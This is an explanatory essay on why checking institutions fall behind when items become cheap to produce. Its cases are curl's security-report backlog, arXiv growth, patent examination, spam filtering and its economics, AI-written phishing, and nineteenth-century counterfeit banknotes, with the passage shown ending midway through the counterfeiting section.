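# When producing content becomes cheaper than checking it: spam, counterfeit money, paper mills, vulnerability reports and the oversight of AI

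## What does it mean for production to outrun checking?

Some institutions check what other people send them. Mail providers sort messages, cashiers look over banknotes, journal referees read manuscripts, and software security teams investigate reported flaws. They can keep up as long as the amount that arrives stays roughly within what their staff can examine. They fall behind when items become easy to produce but remain hard to check.

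The small team behind curl, a free program for moving data across the internet, ran into this problem in spring 2026. In May, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that more than one security report was arriving every day, double the rate of 2025, and that he spent almost all his working days on them. He lists seven people on the security team. Reports pile up unless the team handles them about as fast as they arrive, and any report in the backlog might describe a real security flaw in software with some thirty billion installations.

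### Costs, capacity and the queue

Generation cost is the money or effort needed to produce one item that looks acceptable, whether or not it is. Verification cost is the money or effort needed to find out whether one item is what it is presented as, and it consists mostly of hours of skilled attention. Verification capacity is the number of items an institution can check properly in a given time. If each item takes an hour to check, a team with 100 hours a week has a capacity of 100 items a week. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that such a system can last in science only if the verification cost per item, multiplied by the number of items, stays within what the community can supply. Generation cost is not part of that condition, but it matters because it governs how many items people send.

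The popular form of the idea comes from Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, who remarked in 2013 that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. People call this Brandolini's law, but it is an observation, and the ratio varies enormously. Checking can even take less effort than producing when an item comes with a certificate, meaning evidence, such as a formal proof, that makes it easy to check. The ratio alone does not determine whether an institution falls behind. A journal with too few referees cannot keep up, even though a referee spends only hours on a paper that took its authors a year.

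Suppose a team can properly check 100 items a week. It keeps up when 80 arrive each week, but if arrivals rise to 160, the backlog grows by 60 a week. After ten weeks, 600 items are waiting, and a new arrival waits six weeks to be checked. If arrivals then drop back to 80, the team can reduce the backlog by only 20 items a week, so clearing it takes another thirty weeks.

If the team still clears the queue every week, it has to check 160 items in the time it used to spend on 100, so an hour's check becomes 37 and a half minutes. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) give the general rule in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*. With k times as many manuscripts and the same reviewers, each manuscript gets about 1/k of the checking. They count 230,322 new papers between January and August 2026 on arXiv, the server where many scientists post work before peer review, which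 is 26.8% more than in the same months of 2025. If the server's moderators had the same hours as before, each paper got about a fifth less of their time.

### Delay, shallower checks or refusal

Hiring more checkers would raise capacity. Stenberg asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but said he did not expect them to. If capacity stays fixed, a team can let items wait, check each one less thoroughly, or refuse some without checking them.

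Checkers can maintain their standard by letting items wait, but this delays everyone in the queue, including honest senders. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) study this trade-off for diagnostic services in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*. Another test makes one diagnosis more accurate but keeps everyone else waiting longer, so how much checking an item should get depends partly on how many others are behind it.

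There is good evidence from the US Patent Office that checks get shallower when examiners have less time. The office gives examiners a set number of hours per application and cuts that time by roughly 10 to 15% at each promotion. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman tracked individual examiners through these cuts, using more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. As an examiner's time per application fell by about half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to prepare. Inventors whose patents came from these hurried reviews succeeded less often at the European and Japanese offices, which spend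 more on each application.

The errors ran towards acceptance because the law entitles an applicant to a patent unless the examiner can state grounds for refusing it. An examiner who runs out of time therefore has to grant the patent. An employer with five hundred letters and one free afternoon will instead reject good applicants without reading their letters. The size of the patent effect is less certain than its direction. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, estimate that the office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as the junior ones, but they warn that the effect of a promotion is very hard to separate from that of experience.

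curl tried refusal. The project took no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, except from customers with paid support, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. He feared an avalanche when the form reopened, and it did not come: his weekly update of August 8, 2026 counts seven reports, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he did not yet know whether attackers had made use of the month. Refusal saves so much time because nobody has to judge quality, and for the same reason it can shut out the one item that matters. That autumn the project brought a release forward because of a single report of a serious flaw, according to Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. Had the report come on July 1, it would have waited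 a month.

### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A checker can accept a bad item, which is a miss, or reject a good one, which is a false alarm. A stricter standard usually means fewer misses and more false alarms. How trustworthy the accepted items are depends on both error rates and on the base rate, the share of incoming items that are good.

Take a checker that accepts 90% of good items and 10% of bad ones, and give it 1,000 items.

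| Per 1,000 arrivals | Base rate 15% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Good items arriving | 150 | 50 |
| Good items accepted | 135 | 45 |
| Good items rejected (false alarms) | 15 | 5 |
| Bad items accepted (misses) | 85 | 95 |
| Share of accepted items that are good | 61% | 32% |

In the right-hand column, the checker still makes the same proportion of mistakes on each kind of item, but most of what it accepts is bad. If g is the base rate of good items, a the share of good items accepted and m the share of bad items accepted, then the good share of the accepted pile is ag / (ag + m(1 − g)). As g shrinks, m(1 − g) makes up more of the denominator, so the good share falls.

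Honest senders usually keep sending when a flood begins, so a more realistic example keeps the 150 good items and raises the number of bad ones from 850 to 2,850. The base rate is again 5%. The checker still accepts 135 good items, but it now accepts 285 bad ones too. To get the share of accepted items that are good back to 61% without rejecting more good items, it would have to cut its miss rate from 10% to 3%.

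Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, derive a version of this for AI systems that generate candidate discoveries, check them and keep whatever passes. As the easy discoveries run out, new valid ones make up a shrinking share of what the system generates. If the checker misses a fixed share of invalid candidates, these eventually make up most of what the system keeps, unless their supply shrinks about as fast as that of new valid ones. The tolerable miss rate falls in proportion to the ratio of new valid candidates to invalid ones.

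A base rate near 15% is plausible. According to Stenberg's weekly update of April 11, 2026, curl received seven security reports that week and confirmed one. The counts were the same in the first week of August, though two weeks is a tiny sample.

### Why effort used to act as a filter

Writing a plausible paper used to take months, so most people with nothing to report did not write one. This left checkers with fewer bad papers to screen out, and Ma says that generation cost "served as a rough filter."

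The filter depends on what an item costs to produce. If acceptance is worth 100 to the sender, then with the checker from the table a good item is worth 90 on average, because it has a 90% chance of getting through, and a bad one is worth 10. If either kind costs 20 to produce, the honest sender gains 70 per item on average and the faker loses 10. If the cost falls to 1, the faker gains 9 per item on average and does best by sending as many as possible, even though the checker still rejects nine bad items in ten.

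Effort can also be evidence about the person who made it. An employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be, so they look at something visible, such as education. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that education can serve as a signal of productivity only if it costs weaker candidates more than stronger ones, counting time and strain as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, applicants facing the same reward make the same choice, and the employer cannot use it to tell them apart. A feature that meets this condition is called a costly signal.

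Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. A unit of education costs the weaker group 1 and the stronger group 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everybody else. If that amount is 1.5 units, a weaker worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1 in pay, so only the stronger workers, who spend 0.75, get the education. Suppose a tool, which is not part of Spence's example, cuts both costs to a tenth. A weaker worker can now meet the requirement for 0.15, so everyone meets it, and the employer can no longer tell the two groups apart by applying the same rule.

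In this example the employer could recover by raising its standard tenfold, because the stronger group can still meet it with less effort. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, finds something similar in a model where AI helps weaker applicants more than stronger ones. The signal can survive easier imitation, but a strong applicant may have to produce more to stand out, sometimes so much more that the extra work outweighs what the tool saves. The signal fails when standing out takes more effort than recognition is worth, and both groups then send the same thing. The model is theoretical and has only two levels of ability, but it gives a reason not to assume that easy production always makes a signal worthless.

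Evidence from one real market fits collapse better than a higher bar. On Freelancer.com, workers bid for short jobs with a written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation more closely to the job improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26. Tailoring took effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. Once the models were in wide use, employers were willing to pay far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted successful completion. In a simulation of the market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

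The site introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer then fell by 52%. It also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool, because employers could not tell which were which. Employers relied more on workers' past records on the site, which are harder to fake but which newcomers do not have. The study found no change in total hiring or wages, but those totals cannot show whether the jobs went to less able people, as the simulation predicts.

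### False floods and true floods

An institution can also be overwhelmed by genuine items. Suppose that all 160 items reaching the earlier team each week are genuine, and that the team can see this at a glance, so it makes no misses and no false alarms. The team still has capacity for only 100 a week, so if acting on each item takes an hour, the queue grows by 60 a week.

curl had arrived at roughly this point by May 2026. Stenberg described the reports as better than ever, and halfway through a release cycle the team had already confirmed twelve vulnerabilities, a project record. Each one needed a patch, a search for when the bug had entered the code, and a public advisory. No filter would have spared the team that work.

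The two kinds of flood need different remedies. If the items are false, an institution needs a faster and easier way to tell good from bad, or a way to deter people from sending more bad ones. If the items are true, it needs more people who can act on them, a sensible way to prioritize them, or senders who do part of the work, for instance by attaching a fix. A remedy for false items can do harm when the items are true. For example, a fee that discourages fakers will also discourage a volunteer who has found a real flaw, and the flaw will stay unfixed.

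Most floods contain both good and bad items, and some items are hard to classify. Many of the curl reports that didn't describe vulnerabilities did describe ordinary bugs, so they were mislabelled but useful. Nee and colleagues found 33.5% more entries in arXiv's mathematics listings in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier, and the number of author names with ten or more papers in that period rose from 107 to 289. This surge is harder to classify, because these counts don't show how many of the papers are correct. Even if all of them are, mathematicians have a third more to read, and the important results are harder to find.

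## How did email survive spam?

Since 1982, mail servers have passed messages to one another with a protocol called SMTP, which lets a sender put any name and address in the "From" line. The original version gave the receiving server no way to check either. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) puts the cost of advertising by post at roughly $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters, which gives a firm good reason to choose its addresses carefully. Sending one more email costs almost nothing, so a spammer does best by writing to everyone, while the recipient's side pays for the storage and spends time reading the messages.

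Lorrie Cranor and Brian LaMacchia estimated in *Spam!* (1998) that spam made up about a tenth of the mail reaching the corporate networks they studied. The security company Kaspersky recorded a peak of about 85% in 2009, and some of its competitors put the share near 90% around then. Kaspersky (2026) reports that the share had fallen to 44.99% in 2025, or about 0.8 spam messages per legitimate one, compared with almost six in 2009. Companies' figures differ because each counts only the traffic it sees. Barracuda, another security firm, classed one in three of 3.1 billion emails from January 2026 as malicious or unwanted, according to SME Channels' *AI-Powered Phishing and Stealth Email Attacks Surge Globally*.

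Spam never went away, but email stayed usable because providers learned to keep most of it out of the inbox. Spammers' thin profits also helped.

### What a spammer earns

Kanich and colleagues measured those profits from inside a spam operation. In 2008 a criminal group controlled Storm, a botnet, or network of hijacked computers. Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate machines called proxies to worker machines that mailed the spam. The researchers ran eight of the proxies. As instructions passed through, their software replaced the spammers' links with links to copies of the advertised websites. People received the same spam they would have anyway, but anyone who clicked landed on a site that took no card details and installed no malware.

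The largest of the three campaigns they followed advertised an online pharmacy and ran for 26 days.

| Stage of the pharmacy campaign | Number | Share of emails |
|---|---|---|
| Emails assigned to worker machines | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the copied pharmacy | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 0.000008% |

The 28 shopping baskets came to $2,731.88. The copied site showed an error message at the checkout, so the researchers had to assume that everyone who got that far would have paid. They estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm, so the whole pharmacy campaign would have brought in around $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran all year. They warned against applying these conversion rates to other campaigns.

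The campaign brought in just under $8 per million emails. Hiring someone to send spam cost a little under $80 per million, so the campaign would have lost money at that price. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and paid little beyond the wages of a few programmers. If they were right, a modest extra cost might put a spammer out of business, so a defence doesn't have to stop every message. But spammers can also respond to a better filter by sending more, and for years they did.

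*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the true ratio must be higher, since the estimate compares one country's costs with the whole world's revenue. Most of the harm is the cost of verification, which spammers do not bear. The costs include time spent sorting through junk, real messages lost in the junk folder, and more than five times as much server capacity as mail would otherwise need, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Hern (2012), *The economics of spam*.

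### Filtering by content

Early filters used rules written by hand, such as blocking any message with a certain phrase in the subject line. Spammers could read the rules and reword their messages to avoid them. Statistical filters instead count how often each word appears in mail that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. Mehran Sahami and colleagues described one in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in his essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002). Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five in every 1,000 spam messages and had not yet blocked a legitimate one, though he had tested it only on his own mail.

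Suppose a filter has counted words in 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones.

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| pharmacy | 200 | 4 | 50 to 1 |
| discount | 150 | 30 | 5 to 1 |
| meeting | 5 | 100 | 1 to 20 |

Bayes' rule says how to combine these counts. Start with the odds that any message is spam, before looking at its words, and multiply by the ratio for each word it contains:

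odds of spam = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

If half of all mail is spam, the starting odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. If the message contains "pharmacy" and "discount", the odds rise to 50 × 5 = 250 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. If it also contains "meeting", they fall to 12.5 to 1, or 92.6%. A filter that blocks anything above 99% would stop the first message and deliver the second, which might well come from a pharmacist. The base rate also matters. If spam were 85% of mail, the second message would have a 98.6% probability of being spam. The rule wrongly treats words as independent, but the method works well because the filter only has to put each message on the right side of the threshold.

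Spammers responded by adding innocent words to their messages, which works for the same reason that "meeting" lowered the odds above. But a large provider has the further advantage of seeing the same campaign in many mailboxes at once. Suppose a spammer sends a million near-identical messages to one provider, and the first hundred people to open theirs click "report spam". The provider can then move the other 999,900 to the junk folder before most people have looked, so dealing with the million messages takes only a few minutes of human attention in total.

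This only works if the provider can recognize the copies, so Storm assembled each message from templates and word lists to make no two the same. The variation didn't help much against the big webmail services. Kanich and colleagues added their own test accounts to Storm's address lists and found that Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 15,000 into the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000, and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at the researchers' own department, on slightly lenient settings, let through about one in 760. These numbers come from one campaign and can't be used to rank the services.

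### Judging the sender

Spammers can easily vary the wording of a message, but they still have to send it from some machine. A blocklist is a shared list of internet addresses that have recently sent spam, and a mail server that uses one can refuse a message without reading it. Blocklist operators find these addresses with spam traps, which are email accounts that belong to nobody and so have no reason to receive mail.

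Kanich and colleagues checked one such list every half hour. Of the 40,864 Storm machines that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on it, most of them before the researchers saw them receive any instructions. Half of those listed later were added within an hour and a half. Most domains accepted fewer messages from a machine once it was listed, but many small domains seemed to have no working defence.

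Spammers can get around a blocklist by using the many fresh addresses a botnet supplies or by breaking into ordinary webmail accounts, according to lecture notes from MIT CSAIL's *The economics of spam*. No one can block Gmail or Yahoo outright without losing too much real mail. The notes add that each workaround costs the spammer something.

Reputation is more useful when it attaches to a name, such as a bank's domain, than to a machine. But the receiving server then has to verify that the mail really comes from that domain, and SMTP included no way to do this. Engineers later added one in three parts. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature, which the receiver checks against a key that the domain publishes. A message can pass either check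 for one domain while showing the reader another, so DMARC requires the domain that passed to match the one in the visible "From" address. DMARC also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

A computer can check a signature of this kind in a fraction of a second, but the signature certifies only which domain sent the message, and criminals can register domains too. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes a fake notice from a Romanian bank that carried a valid signature for an unrelated domain in August 2026. Criminals can also send messages through other people's legitimate accounts and services. *VBSpam email security comparative review June 2026* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) includes a fraudulent purchase order that passed all three checks because it came from what was probably a hijacked business account. Another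 fraudster sent a false warning about a web domain through the notification system of Jira, a widely used work-tracking service, so the message arrived with the genuine signature of Jira's owner.

For years many legitimate senders didn't bother with authentication, so receivers could not simply reject mail that lacked it. Google and Yahoo changed this with new rules in February 2024. Google requires anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, offer one-click unsubscribing, and keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.3%. Google later said that unauthenticated mail to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages over 2024. That is a large change in senders' behaviour, but it doesn't show how much spam fell, because some of the drop surely came from ordinary newsletters whose senders had started to authenticate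 them.

Unlike the other two rules, the unsubscribing rule deals with genuine mail that the recipient doesn't want. A customer may be tired of a shop's weekly offers, but a test for fakes won't catch them because the offers are real and the shop is who it says it is. The rule makes it easy for the customer to stop the shop from sending them.

### Charging for each message

The most direct answer to free sending is to charge for it. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email would have cost the pharmacy campaign more than the revenue Kanich and colleagues measured, but an ordinary person would never notice it.

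Collecting a tiny fee from everyone who sends email is hard, so in 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message instead. In this scheme, called proof of work, the puzzle takes much longer to solve than to check. It depends on the message and the recipient, so nobody can reuse an old answer. In Hashcash, a version that Adam Back published in 1997, the sender's computer has to find a number which, when fed with the recipient's address into a scrambling function, gives an output that starts with twenty zeros in binary. Finding the number takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient's computer can check it with one calculation.

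In *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be to hold back a spammer who uses hijacked machines. The two estimates were similar. Using data from a large internet provider, they found that puzzles of that difficulty would prevent a significant number of legitimate senders from carrying on as before.

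Storm shows why. Suppose each message required five minutes of computing, so one machine could send 288 a day. The pharmacy campaign used 31,348 worker machines that the researchers could see, and sent about 18 million emails on each active day. Running around the clock, those machines could still have sent 9 million a day, and their owners would have paid for the electricity. A club with a 10,000-person mailing list would need 35 days of computing on one machine to send a single newsletter.

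MIT CSAIL's notes are more hopeful, arguing that charging per message might greatly reduce spam even if spammers control many machines, because spam is profitable only when it is extremely cheap to send. In the example above, the puzzle does cut the campaign in half, but it harms the club more than the spammer. The obvious fix is to exempt senders with a good record, but a provider that can reliably recognize those senders already has most of what it needs to filter mail without the puzzle. The notes also raise the problem of getting everyone to adopt such a scheme at once, which nobody has solved.

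Charging senders real money didn't catch on either. From 2006 a company called Goodmail charged them up to a cent per message for guaranteed delivery to AOL users. Campaigners objected that charities and other senders who couldn't pay would get worse service, and Goodmail closed in 2011. Journals that charge authors to submit papers have the advantage of knowing whom to bill.

### Going after the payments

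A spammer who sells pills needs a website, a domain name, a supplier and a way to take card payments. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues followed this chain in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected spam links for three months, traced the sites behind them, and placed more than a hundred orders to see which banks took the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software in their data.

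The sellers could easily replace almost everything except their banks. A new domain cost a few dollars and took minutes to set up. To replace a bank, a seller had to find one of the few willing to accept a high-risk customer, complete the paperwork and wait, perhaps for weeks.

Some brand owners acted on this by buying goods from the sites, identifying the bank from the card transaction and complaining to Visa or Mastercard, whose rules forbid banks to process illegal sales. Damon McCoy and colleagues studied the results in *Priceless* (2012), partly through the sellers' records and forum posts. Where brand owners kept complaining, banks closed the accounts, and several operations selling pirated software gave up. Others moved to new banks. Some sellers began to vet their customers to keep out test buyers, which also lost them real sales.

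It is hard to say how much this reduced spam overall. Kaspersky's annual figure fell from about 82% in 2010 to 72% in 2012, but police and technology companies shut down several large botnets in the same period. The method also works only against spammers who sell something. A criminal who steals passwords doesn't need a merchant account, and most of the difficult samples in the 2026 filter tests are of that kind. Rao and Reiley had warned that proposals to solve spam tend to overlook how well spammers adapt.

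### What the defences cost

A provider with more mailboxes spends less per message on fighting spam, since it sees more copies of each campaign and can spread the cost of its engineers. In the working-paper version, Reiley and Rao (2012) give this as one reason why a few companies came to provide most email. Those companies now set the rules for everybody else without a vote, as they did with the 0.3% limit in the 2024 requirements.

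Filter tests suggest that an organization without a commercial service would receive more spam and have more legitimate email blocked. Virus Bulletin, a British company, sends the same stream of mail to many filters at once. In its June 2026 test, the free program Rspamd caught 68% of spam and blocked 39 of 1,177 legitimate emails, or one in thirty. Eight of the ten commercial products caught about 99.9% or more of the spam and blocked no legitimate email. Better configuration might narrow the gap, but a small organization would have to find someone to do it.

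Even the best filters lose some real mail. A filter with no false alarms in a test of 1,177 messages could still wrongly flag as many as one in 400 real messages, because the sample is too small to rule that out. False alarms also do more harm than missed spam, because people can delete spam from their inbox but may never learn that a job offer went to the junk folder. Virus Bulletin's scoring therefore counts each percentage point of false alarms five times as heavily as a point of missed spam.

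Filters can even block reports of abuse. APWG, an industry body, collects phishing emails that users forward to it, but its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) notes that mail systems sometimes block the forwarded messages because they look harmful. These false alarms deprive defenders of some of the evidence they use to recognize the next attack.

People who run their own mail servers have an even harder time. A new server has no reputation, and a large provider may treat an unknown sender as suspicious. Carlos Fenollosa, a Spanish engineer, wrote in 2022 that he was giving up after hosting his own email for 23 years. He had set up everything correctly, but the big providers often blocked his messages or dropped them without telling him. Newcomers on Freelancer.com had similar trouble because they had no track record.

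### Spam written by language models

Language models can reword a message endlessly at almost no cost, which threatens any filter that relies on recognizing copies. Spammers adopted them quickly. *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a study conducted with Barracuda, examined unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. The researchers trained detectors to recognize AI-written text and tested them on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People had almost certainly written those emails, so any that the detectors flagged counted as errors. By April 2025, the detectors attributed 51% of spam to AI, but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

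Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) reports that the AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors than emails written by people, and that some were reworded versions of the same message. They were no more urgent in tone and used the same tricks.

Other estimates vary widely. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* repeats a figure of 83% of phishing emails. SecureWorld's *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security* reports a share of 1 to 4% of detected attacks for most of 2025, then 56% in December among attacks that had got past filters. These figures come from companies' own reports and don't count the same things. The study by Hao and colleagues is the most careful of these, but it used mail already identified as bad, so it can't show how much went undetected.

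Wang reports in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (2025) that Hao expected the cleaner language to make spam harder to detect. The filter tests show no sign of a collapse in detection. Bitdefender's product missed about 50 spam messages per million in June 2025, according to Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025). It missed about 180 per million in June 2026 and 60 in September, with no false alarms in any of the three tests. Nine of the ten commercial products earned a certificate in September.

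The likely reason is that a language model changes only the text. The spammer still needs machines to send from, a domain with a decent reputation and a page for the victim to visit, and filters examine all of these. Răileanu and Luca explain that certain messages were hard to block because they had valid signatures from plausible senders, and links that showed a harmless page to any visitor that looked like an automated scanner. They hardly mention good writing. Defenders also have language models. Cloudflare, which filters email for companies, uses them to sort millions of unwanted messages into detailed categories, which was previously too large a job for it.

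Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) warned that a product with a 98% catch rate in the test will not necessarily catch 98% of a customer's spam. These tests are also a poor measure of how well filters catch targeted email, because much of the test mail comes from spam traps, which attract mass campaigns. An email written for one person will not turn up in a trap, and there are no other copies for anyone to report.

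Personalized phishing emails used to take a person time to research and write, so they were rare. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, automated the work in an experiment on about 7,700 people at a university, as part of its security training. Their program searched the web for each email address, then had one language model write a profile of the person and another write an email based on it. On average, 10.0% of recipients clicked on the link, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing and 24.2% for emails that people had personalized by hand. In a smaller experiment with 101 participants, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, found that 54% clicked whether the email came from AI or human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam-like messages. Both experiments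 measured how people respond to an email, so they don't show how many such emails a filter would stop.

Each personalized email in the university experiment cost about three cents, which came to 30 cents per click. Storm's pharmacy took in about 26 cents per visitor in 2008. At those prices, someone using the method to sell pills would roughly break even, but a thief seeking the password to a company's bank account could easily afford it.

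## How did paper money survive cheap counterfeiting?

Mail providers check most email for its recipients, but people who accept banknotes have to check them themselves, usually in a few seconds at a shop counter. Anyone who misses a fake can lose its full value, because banks and police confiscate counterfeits without compensation. In the United States before the Civil War, checking banknotes was too difficult for most people.

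### Ten thousand kinds of money

The US federal government issued no paper money until 1861. Private banks printed their own notes, which promised to pay the holder in gold or silver coin. The historian Stephen Mihm's *Accept No Imitations* (Commonplace, 2004) reports that 1,562 banks had put more than ten thousand kinds of notes into circulation by 1860. Each bank chose its own sizes, colours and pictures, and some notes showed Santa Claus. Counterfeiters copied these notes, or altered them to show a higher value or a sounder bank. They also made up new designs and put real banks' names on them, since few people knew what the real notes looked like.

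A merchant had to find out whether a note was genuine and whether the bank behind it could pay. Brokers who traded in distant banks' notes published lists of what each was worth, often below face value. By the 1830s publishers were also selling counterfeit detectors, which described known fakes for shopkeepers to look up. According to the Historic New Orleans Collection's *A Nation of Counterfeiters*, there were more than eighty of these publications. Looking up a note kept the customer waiting, and a fake that had appeared since the last issue would not be in it.

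The confusion also cost honest people money. Dillistin's *Bank note reporters and counterfeit detectors* reprints an 1815 newspaper report about a New York wood sawyer whose wages were paid with a two-dollar note issued by a Schenectady bank. A grocer refused to take it at full value, although it was as good as the city's own notes. The newspaper thought the grocer knew this and was taking advantage of a poor man who could not prove it.

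Nobody knows what share of the money was fake. The U.S. Secret Service gives a figure of nearly one-third for the end of the Civil War, and Osborne mentions an estimate that may have been as high as half. Mihm found claims from the time that ranged from a tenth to a half. These are guesses, because nobody could take a proper sample of the notes in circulation. An 1862 count of 5,902 different counterfeits is more precise, but it doesn't show how many notes were fake, because a counterfeiter might have printed a dozen copies of one and thousands of another.

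The system worked better than these numbers suggest, partly because most notes stayed near the bank that issued them. *The Extent of the Market for Early American Bank Notes* (Bodenhorn, 2023) examined the notes from other banks that 17 Pennsylvania banks held in March 1842. Most came from within about 50 miles, so the people handling them were likely to know them. Each additional known counterfeit of a bank's notes was associated with about 9% higher odds that another bank avoided those notes altogether. Counterfeiters therefore harmed the bank whose notes they copied, as well as whoever accepted the fakes.

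Mihm attributes the problem to the variety of notes. The economist George Selgin, replying to him for the Cato Institute, instead blames state laws that prevented banks from opening branches across the country. A bank that receives a rival's note has reason to send it back for payment, and the rival's clerks are experts on their own notes. Notes return faster when banks have many branches, so counterfeits don't circulate for long. Selgin cites an 1821 pamphlet which put the losses from forged Scottish notes at no more than £500 between 1815 and 1820. The pamphlet was part of a campaign against the Bank of England's privileges, so the figure should be treated with some caution, but the mechanism is plausible. When banks stopped redeeming notes for coin after the crisis of 1837, notes from invented banks became a particular problem in Canada and the neighbouring states. The Bank of Canada explains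 that redemption had been a major way of authenticating notes.

### One currency and one police force

During the Civil War, the federal government began issuing its own notes, called greenbacks. Congress then passed laws in 1863 and 1864 creating a system of national banks. *The Efficiency of Private E-Money-Like Systems* (Weber, 2015) quotes Abraham Lincoln's case for notes "uniform in appearance and security". Each national bank still issued notes under its own name, but the notes shared a common set of designs and the federal government guaranteed them. After 1866 no other banks issued notes.

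A merchant now had only a few designs to learn and no longer had to judge whether a distant bank could pay. This made checking easier for everyone without requiring more skill. But a good fake could now pass anywhere in the country, and counterfeiters soon copied the greenbacks.

The government founded the Secret Service in 1865 to catch counterfeiters. Mihm judges that its agents had largely eradicated counterfeiting by the early twentieth century. An arrest can stop thousands of fakes before anyone has to examine them. But the new currency and the Secret Service arrived within three years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

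### Scanners and colour printers

Counterfeiting once required an engraver, a printing press and suitable paper. In the 1990s, scanners and colour printers let people make passable notes at home. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) studies what happened, using data mostly from the Secret Service. The data include every counterfeit US note the agency recorded in the country between 1995 and 2004. Police seized about 5.6 million of these before they entered circulation. Another 8.5 million were "passed" notes, which someone had accepted as real before they were detected.

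| Share of passed fakes made digitally | 1995 | 1998 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | 85% | 98% |
| $20 | 14% | 88% | 98% |
| $100 | 12% | 53% | 55% |

These shares exclude fakes that the study labels "Colombian". Many of the fake $100 notes still came from conventional presses, probably because a more valuable note justifies the cost of better printing.

From 1970 to 1985, only about 10% of known counterfeits reached circulation, and police seized the rest. By 2000–2007, about 80% reached circulation. Yet relative to genuine money, fakes reaching circulation rose by only about 75% after 1970, so the total, including seized fakes, fell by more than half. The new technology moved much of the work of detection from the police to the public. One likely reason is that someone with a home printer can make a few notes at a time, which leaves no large stock for police to find.

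Quercioli and Smith estimate that about 1 in 10,000 US notes is counterfeit. The public lost $80 million to counterfeits in 2011, more than twice as much as in 2003. Counts of seized and passed notes exclude fakes that nobody spots, and the study describes one $100 counterfeit so good that banks could not detect it.

### How much checking is worthwhile?

Quercioli and Smith explain the low rate with a model in which people choose how carefully to look at each note. More effort gives them a better chance of catching a fake, but it costs time and attention. Someone who accepts a note loses money only if three things happen: the note is fake, they fail to notice, and the next person or bank they give it to does notice. The cost they try to keep down is therefore:

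cost = effort of checking + (share of notes that are fake × chance of missing a fake × chance that the next person catches it × value of the note)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a glance costs nothing and catches half of all fakes, while a careful look costs one cent of a cashier's time and catches 80%. The next person would catch 70%.

| Situation | Cost with a glance | Cost with a careful look |
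|---|---|---|
| $100 note, 1 in 1,000 fake | 3.5 cents | 2.4 cents |
| $20 note, 1 in 1,000 fake | 0.7 cents | 1.3 cents |
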